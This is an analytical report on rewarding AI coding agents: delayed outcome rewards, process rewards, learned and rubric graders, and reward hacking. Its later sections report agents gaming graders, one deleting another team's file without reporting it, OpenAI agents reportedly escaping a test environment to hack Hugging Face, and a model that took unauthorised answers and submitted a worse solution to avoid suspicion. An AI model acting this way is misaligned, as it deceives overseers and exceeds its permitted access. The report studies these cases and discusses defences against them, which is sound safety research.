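Suppose each round of feedback removes a tenth of the faults that the policy still tends to produce. After six rounds, 53% of the faults remain, and after 50 rounds about 0.5% do. Fifty rounds take a little over eight hours if each requires a ten-minute test, and 75 years if each requires an eighteen-month wait. The figure of a tenth is invented, but any steady rate of improvement gives a similar contrast. Fast feedback also makes it practical to learn from huge numbers of attempts. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Silver and Sutton describe, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

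Running many projects at once gives a lab more data from each round, but it doesn't make the rounds shorter. Suppose a lab put the AI's caches in a thousand shops and left a thousand similar shops without one. After eighteen months it would know quite precisely whether those caches were a good idea, and it could compare many different designs. All thousand caches would come from the same version of the policy, though, so the lab would have to wait another eighteen months to learn what the improved policy gets wrong.

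The lab could also start a new batch of shops every month. After the first eighteen months, verdicts would arrive monthly, but each would be about a policy that was eighteen months old. Models change quickly, and so do the typical faults in their patches, as METR's comparison of successive Claude models showed. A verdict on an old model's caches is still useful as general evidence about caches, but less useful for finding the current model's weaknesses.

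Simulation shortens the delay more directly. AI agents can make a year's worth of later changes to a program in a day or so, but only the changes that somebody thinks to include. They can also search for faults that were present from the start, like the kernel bug with the twenty-minute test. For those faults, a simulated year may be nearly as good as a real one. But a policy that trains for long in the same simulation will get good at handling the particular kinds of change that the simulation contains.

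The evidence on existing automatic tools is mixed. Qu credits fuzzers, which test a program with many unusual inputs, with part of the faster discovery of kernel bugs. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that introducing fuzzers did not significantly reduce how long memory-related flaws went unfixed, even though fuzzers are good at finding them. These results may be compatible, because a new tool catches fresh bugs early but also finds very old ones, which raise the average age of the bugs fixed that year. Qu saw this effect in the kernel data, where bugs fixed in 2025 were 2.8 years old on average, compared with 2.1 years for the whole history.

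Byrnes would object to this way of counting. When he considers whether a reward button would need a vast number of presses, he denies that all learning has to work like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which needed millions of rewards to get good at Go. People didn't need millions of attempts to reach the moon, and someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table, work out the buses and go back.

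This is a fair point about motivation, but the diner already knew how to book tables and catch buses, and the meal only gave a reason to do it. Similarly, a few rewards might be enough to make an AI use what it already understands about which caches cause trouble. If it doesn't understand this, a few rewards won't teach it, and it has to learn some other way.

### Finding the decision that was at fault

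A late reward also has to be divided among all the decisions that led to it. An AI that ran the shop's software for eighteen months would have made thousands of decisions, from the cache's expiry time to the name of a variable. If the owner is unhappy at the end and gives a reward of zero, the training method described at the start of the report makes every one of those decisions less likely, including the good ones. These errors average out only if there are enough attempts.

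A rough calculation shows how many are enough. Suppose N independent decisions contribute equally to how well a project turns out. Each then explains 1/N of the variation between projects, which means a correlation of 1/√N with the result. For one decision's effect to reach twice its standard error, the lab needs about

4N projects.

With 5,000 decisions per project, this would take 20,000 projects, each eighteen months long. Important decisions have larger effects, so detecting them would take fewer projects. If the cache alone explained 5% of the variation, about 80 projects would be enough.

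When something breaks, engineers look for the cause. Each of the kernel's tags, for example, records that somebody traced a fault to the change that caused it, sometimes after more than a decade. An AI agent could investigate in the same way and trace the fault to one decision, so that training left the other 4,999 alone. An AI that keeps learning while it works can also use much more than the final verdict. Silver and Sutton suggest that such a system should learn a model of the world that predicts the consequences of its actions. Every error log and complaint along the way can improve those predictions.

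According to Qu, only about 28% of the kernel changes that mention a fix carry a proper tag, though some of the others may not be bug fixes at all. Investigation also works best when a fault has one cause. In the web shop, an investigator would probably blame the supplier import, because it wrote to the database without clearing the cache. That would be correct but incomplete. The first developer had mixed the cache's code in with the shop's own, so the developer who wrote the import had no easy way to know about it. Dividing the blame between them requires deciding what good engineering requires, which is the judgement that rewarding results was supposed to avoid.

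### Rewarding sound steps instead

The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step as the system takes it. AI safety researchers have compared the two approaches for an AI that writes code for a business. People reward the process by reading the code, asking the AI to explain its decisions and evaluating everything without running it. They reward the outcome by running the code, monitoring how much computing it uses and seeing what users report in the first hour.

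The comparison suggests that process rewards meaningfully reduce quality. Running an engineer's code is a very useful way to evaluate it, especially as engineers become better than the people judging them. A reviewer might reject an unusual cache design that would have worked very well. This is Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement, and it applies most strongly to designs that would teach people something new.

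Outcome rewards have a different drawback because they favour whatever looks good when the project is judged. Suppose the owner judges every project after twelve months. A careful cache takes three weeks to build and never causes trouble, while a careless one takes one week and causes trouble in month eighteen. The careless cache looks better at month twelve, so training makes such caches more common, even if no system plans to deceive anyone. Judging later would catch this cache but favour ones that cause trouble after the new date. A system that seeks the reward itself could also deliberately hide evidence of problems.

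An hour of user reports also covers very little time. It can show that the new cache is fast and that nothing has crashed, but not how the cache will perform over time. For faults that take a long time to appear, the practical choice is therefore between a real result that arrives too late to be used often and an early judgement that may be wrong.

| | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
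| When it arrives | After the results, perhaps years later | The same day |
| Can reward a good idea that experts dislike | Yes | Rarely |
| Shows which step was at fault | Only after an investigation | Yes, if the judge is right |
| Main source of error | Faults that appear after the verdict | Steps that look sound but aren't |

Rewarding only short-term results doesn't avoid the choice. Byrnes says goals such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour might make a system less dangerous, but only by giving up its ability to make good long-term plans. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a compromise called MONA, in which the system optimises one step at a time and an overseer does the long-term thinking when deciding whether to approve each step. Byrnes finds this too limiting, because the system can't carry out a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. That may be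 an acceptable loss for ordinary engineering, since a company has reasons to avoid designs that none of its engineers understand.

Process judgements can also be good. In 1965, Hoare wanted the compiler to guarantee that references were safe, and a reviewer who held the design to that aim could have objected to null immediately. A careful reviewer of the 2006 kernel change could have noticed that the developer had removed the line that lowered the count and kept the one that raised it.

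### Training early judges on old results

The two kinds of reward can work together, because a judge can learn from old results which early signs to look for. Qu built something close to this for kernel bugs, called VulnBERT. It combines a language model for code with 51 hand-designed features, such as whether a change raises a count without lowering it again. It learned from past changes that turned out to contain bugs, and it predicts whether a new change will. Trained on data up to 2023 and tested on 2024, it flagged 92.2% of the changes that introduced bugs and 1.2% of the safe ones. It gave the 2006 change a 72% risk, although that change may have been in its training data.

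These numbers are impressive for a prediction that is available on the day of the change, but they are less useful than they look. The reported precision of 98.7% implies that about half the changes in the test introduced bugs. If only one change in fifty did, the same error rates would make 39% of the warnings false. Some of the "safe" changes may also contain bugs that nobody has found yet. And if Qu split the data by when the bugs entered the code, every bug in the test was found within about two years, so the test can't measure how well the system predicts bugs that go unnoticed for ten.

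Qu also says that VulnBERT can't catch logic errors that leave no visible pattern in the code, and that it has trouble with bugs that span several files. The stale-price bug in the web shop left no visible pattern and spanned several files. A larger language model could read the whole program and might do better, but it would still need examples of caches that went wrong slowly, along with the original code.

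Some of those examples already exist, because open-source projects have decades of history. A lab could train a judge on that history now and use it to score thousands of new designs a day, while recent results slowly corrected it. But the history consists mostly of code written by people. If AI systems design caches in new ways, or make mistakes that people rarely make, the old results will be a poor guide to their designs, and the lab will have to wait for new results to train the judge on.

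## Whether generated rewards hold up when a system is trained on them

A judge that learned from old caches could grade almost all of today's code correctly and still be a bad reward, because training reinforces whatever scores highest, including answers the judge scores too highly by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge's errors only add noise when it grades a fixed set of answers, but any consistent error becomes an incentive during training.

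A small error can grow quickly. Suppose a policy solves half its tasks, and one attempt in a thousand contains something that always fools the grader, such as a confident design document. Anyone who checked the grader on a thousand ordinary attempts would expect to find about one mistake. Now suppose each round of training makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward. Attempts that fool the grader earn 1 and the rest earn 0.5 on average, so the odds of fooling it double every round. Such attempts make up about half of the total after ten rounds and 97% after 15. (Real training is messier, and the policy's honest work would also improve, which would slow this down.)

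### A theorem about substitute rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) what it earns under the proxy. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

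Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. If no such pair of policies exists, a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score, so the proxy is a safe substitute.

Their example is a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house. Each room has a true value to the owner and a value under the proxy:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Safe? | Reason |
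|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | The proxy never prefers one clean room to two |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) to the kitchen (worth 3) |

Roughly, a proxy can leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. A test suite for the web shop's cache is unlikely to meet this condition, because it leaves out eighteen months of maintenance, which matters more than many of the small behaviours it checks.

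The robot in the table always cleans the same rooms, so it has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if we consider all stochastic policies (those that can act at random), two reward functions are safe substitutes only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Neither case gives a useful substitute, because a system can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a reward with the same ranking doesn't simplify the objective.

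The proxy in the second row can rank robots in the wrong order when their behavior is partly random. One robot cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom on nine days out of ten. The proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

The proof is short for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. If two non-constant rewards are safe substitutes, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of the two follows the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy π ties with one such mixture on the true reward, at λ = α, and with one on the proxy, at λ = β. If α and β differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, so the rewards would be hackable, contradicting the assumption. So α and β are equal for every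 π, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose afresh at every step. It still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones.

If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, the true reward always has a substitute that is safe, not constant, and does not simply reproduce the same ranking. This doesn't help much in practice, because language models normally sample their words from a probability distribution, and the proof builds the substitute by adjusting the true reward, which nobody has for software engineering.

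Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts even tiny reversals and those between policies that training would never reach. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to produce hacking, and that people had usually managed to avoid it in practice. The theorem applies equally to generated rewards and those that people write. But it rules out a generator that turns good engineering into a simpler reward that any policy can safely maximise without limit. Skalse and colleagues suggest using proxy rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

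### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security startup Gray Swan, is the widest current comparison of how often AI agents cheat. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

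| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

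An average over 25 scenarios can hide cheating that is concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If a lab generated thousands of environments and a few resembled that scenario, training could reinforce cheating in those few.

Models also seem to cheat more on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The lowest cheating rate was 0%, but models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The paper suggests that later training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, cheating rates on ordinary tasks will understate the problem in reinforcement learning, because labs deliberately train on tasks that the model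 usually fails.

In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification, often describing the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. This makes cheating easier to spot, but it also suggests that telling a model to be honest may not be enough if it doesn't classify the shortcut as dishonest.

Government evaluators have seen the same behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests run by AISI, the UK government's AI safety body. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. It searched the records for rule-breaking with a language model, which can miss cases, so it treats its counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents solving benchmark tasks, including some in SWE-bench Verified, with information they wouldn't have in the setting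 the test was meant to imitate.

The most serious known case happened in July 2026. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

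Exploits can spread in systems that use many agents at once to search for rewards or research ideas. Anthropic's automated researchers are one such system, and some of them gamed their score. A shared record of successful attempts helps agents build on good ideas, but they can all learn the same exploit from one bad entry.

### What happens to learned graders

A reward model or model judge gives a policy more to exploit than a test suite does, since it can be wrong about any text it reads. Skalse and colleagues describe early evidence from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained game-playing agents on learned rewards in 2018. The learned reward and the true score rose together at first, but then the true score collapsed while the learned reward kept rising. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt saw similar collapses with proxies they had written by hand, and found reward hacking in five of the nine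 settings they tried.

Sudden collapses are hard to catch by watching a proxy, because the proxy looks fine throughout. Anyone who plans to stop training when something looks wrong needs a separate measurement of the true result.

In a toy experiment with almost no outside standard, Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small language model grade its own answers from 0 to 9, without criteria, and trained it on the grades. The training didn't directly reward the model for giving high grades. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answer as a complete draft worth ten out of ten. The experiment shows that a reward can be easy to generate and have almost no connection to the quality of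 the work. It provides little evidence about how a strong model would grade code, because the model had only 2 billion parameters and the questions were mostly about itself.

More careful reward designs do much better, although the first two tried in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) failed. Rosu and Wang trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, an open-ended task a bit like reviewing code. Both rewards scored each investigation on its own, and the model hacked them by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

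A judge then compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. This method held up better in training. Training also had to include targets with nothing wrong with them, since otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The final auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 on audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its skill carried over to harder targets in a different setup.

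This is good evidence that a model judge can remain reliable when a system is trained against it on an open-ended task. But Rosu and Wang had planted the hidden behaviours themselves, so they knew what a good investigation should find. A lab could train a reviewer in the same way by planting a stale-price bug in the web shop. The method would be harder to apply to design questions, such as whether the shop should have a cache, because the lab couldn't as easily set the right answer in advance.

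### Rubrics built to resist exploitation

Yu and colleagues designed a rubric reward to hold up when a system is trained on it. They tested it on questions about images, where part of an answer is often easy to check and the rest needs judgement. As in Reward Engine, several strong models propose criteria and another step merges them.

The reward uses ordinary code wherever it can. If a criterion concerns something definite, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model only extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The model isn't shown the correct time, so it can't copy it by mistake. A language model judges the criteria that code can't check. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward overall, so good formatting can't make up for a serious fault.

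For the cache, a language model might list every function that changes a price, and a program could check that each one clears the stored searches. The judge would no longer have to decide whether the cache "handles price changes properly", a decision that a confident explanation can influence.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The average was 73.5 before training. It rose to between 76.4 and 77.4 with right-or-wrong rewards, and to between 77.7 and 78.2 with the rubric reward. The right-or-wrong reward often stopped helping or did harm later in training, while the rubric reward usually kept helping for longer.

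They also built 1,000 abnormal answers to test the grader, including answers with no final conclusion and answers written to trick it:

| Version of the grader | Correct on ordinary answers | Credit wrongly given when the conclusion is missing | Credit wrongly given to adversarial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
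| With the correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

The three versions perform almost equally well on ordinary answers, with the one without the checking program slightly ahead. A lab that tested only on ordinary answers might choose that version, although it is easier to fool. Rubric generators should therefore have to pass tests on deliberately bad answers before anyone trains on their output.

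The full design still gives undeserved credit on 18% of the adversarial cases. Yu and colleagues also saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and reported the one that did best on the benchmarks. This is a sensible way to stop before the policy overfits the reward, but it needs benchmarks with known answers. A lab that trains on design rubrics has no equivalent and must rely on expert reviews and the slow results of real projects to decide when to stop.

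### Models that learn to please the grader

A policy might learn to work out what any grader rewards and produce it, which is more general than learning to exploit one grader. As long as graders reward good work, this behavior looks exactly like good engineering.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI describe a way to measure how far a model is seeking reward. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what its grader rewards. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The model is seeking reward to the extent that each copy leans further than the other towards what its own grader rewards. The researchers used training rather than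 a prompt because a capable model might not believe preferences stated in a prompt, or might realise it was being tested.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one coding task, the model can finish only by breaking a promise it made to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
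|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second experiment used harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, with no grader involved. So the model hadn't just become more willing to follow whatever the documents described.

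These results come from one run of a model that is now old, and the trend was clearer on some evaluations than others. Safety training might also reduce the effect. The experiment is still strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can unintentionally make a model give more weight to its grader.

Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original model shifted towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points, and the cheating versions shifted by 86. The researchers cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on open reward hacking led to more misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat went on to more serious misbehaviour.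 A loophole in a generated coding reward could therefore lead to misbehaviour beyond bad patches.

For the web shop, the problem would appear after training, when the model works for a shop owner who can't read code. If the model's goal is to satisfy graders, it has no particular reason to make price changes easy to track, which a model with the goal of building a good cache will do whether or not anyone checks.

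### Why variety may make this worse

Pleasing the grader works in every environment, so it can survive the variety that is meant to defeat narrow tricks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more generally that training reinforces widely applicable ways of thinking in more situations.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training, so that researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively. *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still become dominant if the training was varied enough.

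Training across several environments can favor working out what the grader rewards over using tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a policy can score well either way, and each environment's trick starts out 10,000 times as likely as working out what the grader rewards. Each round of training in an environment doubles the weight of whatever scores well there. After 20 rounds in a single environment, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 10,000 times as likely. If the 20 rounds are split evenly across five environments, each trick's weight doubles only four times. The weight of working out what the grader rewards doubles 20 times if it carries over completely, which makes it about 6.6 times as likely as each trick.

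However, doing the task properly also works in every environment, so variety should favour good engineering too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI are studying whether traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness can spread in this way when models train on beneficial behaviour in varied, realistic situations. Variety alone doesn't favour either a good engineer or a reward-seeker over the other, because their rewards differ only when the grader is wrong in a way that the policy can predict.

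Small differences in reward compound over training. Suppose honest work earns 0.90 on average, while exploiting a few predictable faults in the generated graders earns 0.92. If each round of training scales the probability of each approach in proportion to its average reward, the odds of exploiting the faults rather than working honestly grow by a factor of (0.92/0.90)¹⁰⁰, or about nine, over 100 rounds.

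The success of a plan to generate 100,000 environments depends heavily on whether the graders make the same errors. If the errors are random, a policy can't gain much by anticipating them. But if one language model wrote all the graders, they may share its weaknesses, such as giving long explanations too much credit. The policy could then learn one way to score well with all of them, even though the environments would look varied. Using several unrelated models to write the graders should help, though models trained on similar data may share many weaknesses.

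Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding more kinds of training tasks will remove reward-seeking once it has appeared. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards gets the same high reward as a model with the intended goal, so training does not penalise it.

### Defences and how well they work

Simple changes to close known loopholes in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* environments cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still solved just as many tasks. A lab could apply such changes automatically to every environment it generates.

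Another common answer is to hide the tests so that a policy can't tailor its code to them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment that made cheating easy, and both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated openly. Hidden tests added very little to the detection of cheating, while a model judge was highly effective in clear cases. Hidden tests may still discourage cheating, but if they determine the reward, a policy can gradually learn what they check without reading them. Tests that a lab never uses for training stay informative for longer.

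Several judges can also check the same work, though this helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If three judges make independent mistakes and each wrongly accepts 18% of adversarial answers, all three accept only about 0.6% of them. But training reinforces the answers that every judge accepts, so it favors answers that exploit the mistakes the judges share.

Labs can also revise the reward as they discover exploits. Feng and colleagues' Reward Engine does this between rounds of work, and Sapora and colleagues' GRACE adds new examples from the policy's own behaviour. This should remove a known loophole, but the policy may keep what it learned. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat they saw, and most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Those agents were reading a shared record, not being trained, so the result may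 not transfer directly to training. Still, it is a good reason to keep failed exploits out of any record agents can read.

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour counts as following them. Training is then less likely to teach the model that what graders reward differs from what developers want. Højmark and colleagues say this partly helps but can still have undesirable effects on other behaviour.

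The best argument that repairs can keep up with cheating is the low cheating rate of the newest models. OpenAI's agents hacked another company to pass a test in July, and by November its best model cheated in under 1% of Gray Swan's runs. The two settings are very different, so these results don't measure an improvement. But cheating rates differ between developers, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating by working on it. If cheating were an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning, we would expect the leading labs to have similar rates.

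Low rates of cheating still call for caution. Højmark and colleagues show examples of several models recognising a test of reward-seeking and giving the answer the testers seem to want. They also cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Decoder reports AISI's warning that even a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models improve, because they could find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

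*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can reliably record when an agent uses one. It also tests whether instructions prevent exploits that they don't mention. A lab could plant similar loopholes in its generated environments and discard any training run in which the policy starts using them more often. This would catch a policy that looks for loopholes in general, including ones the lab doesn't know about, unless the policy learned to recognise the planted ones.

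Repairs therefore seem to be keeping up with clear violations at the leading labs, at least on ordinary tasks. This is much harder to claim for design rewards, because a policy can usually score well on a design rubric without breaking any rule. Suppose the shop's rubric gives points for explaining when the cache clears its data. After enough training, the policy might write an excellent explanation for every cache, including caches the shop doesn't need. A monitor for cheating would flag nothing, and a test like Gray Swan's would count the run as honest. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare the rubric's scores with a judgement that the policy hadn't trained on, and repeat the comparison as the policy changed.
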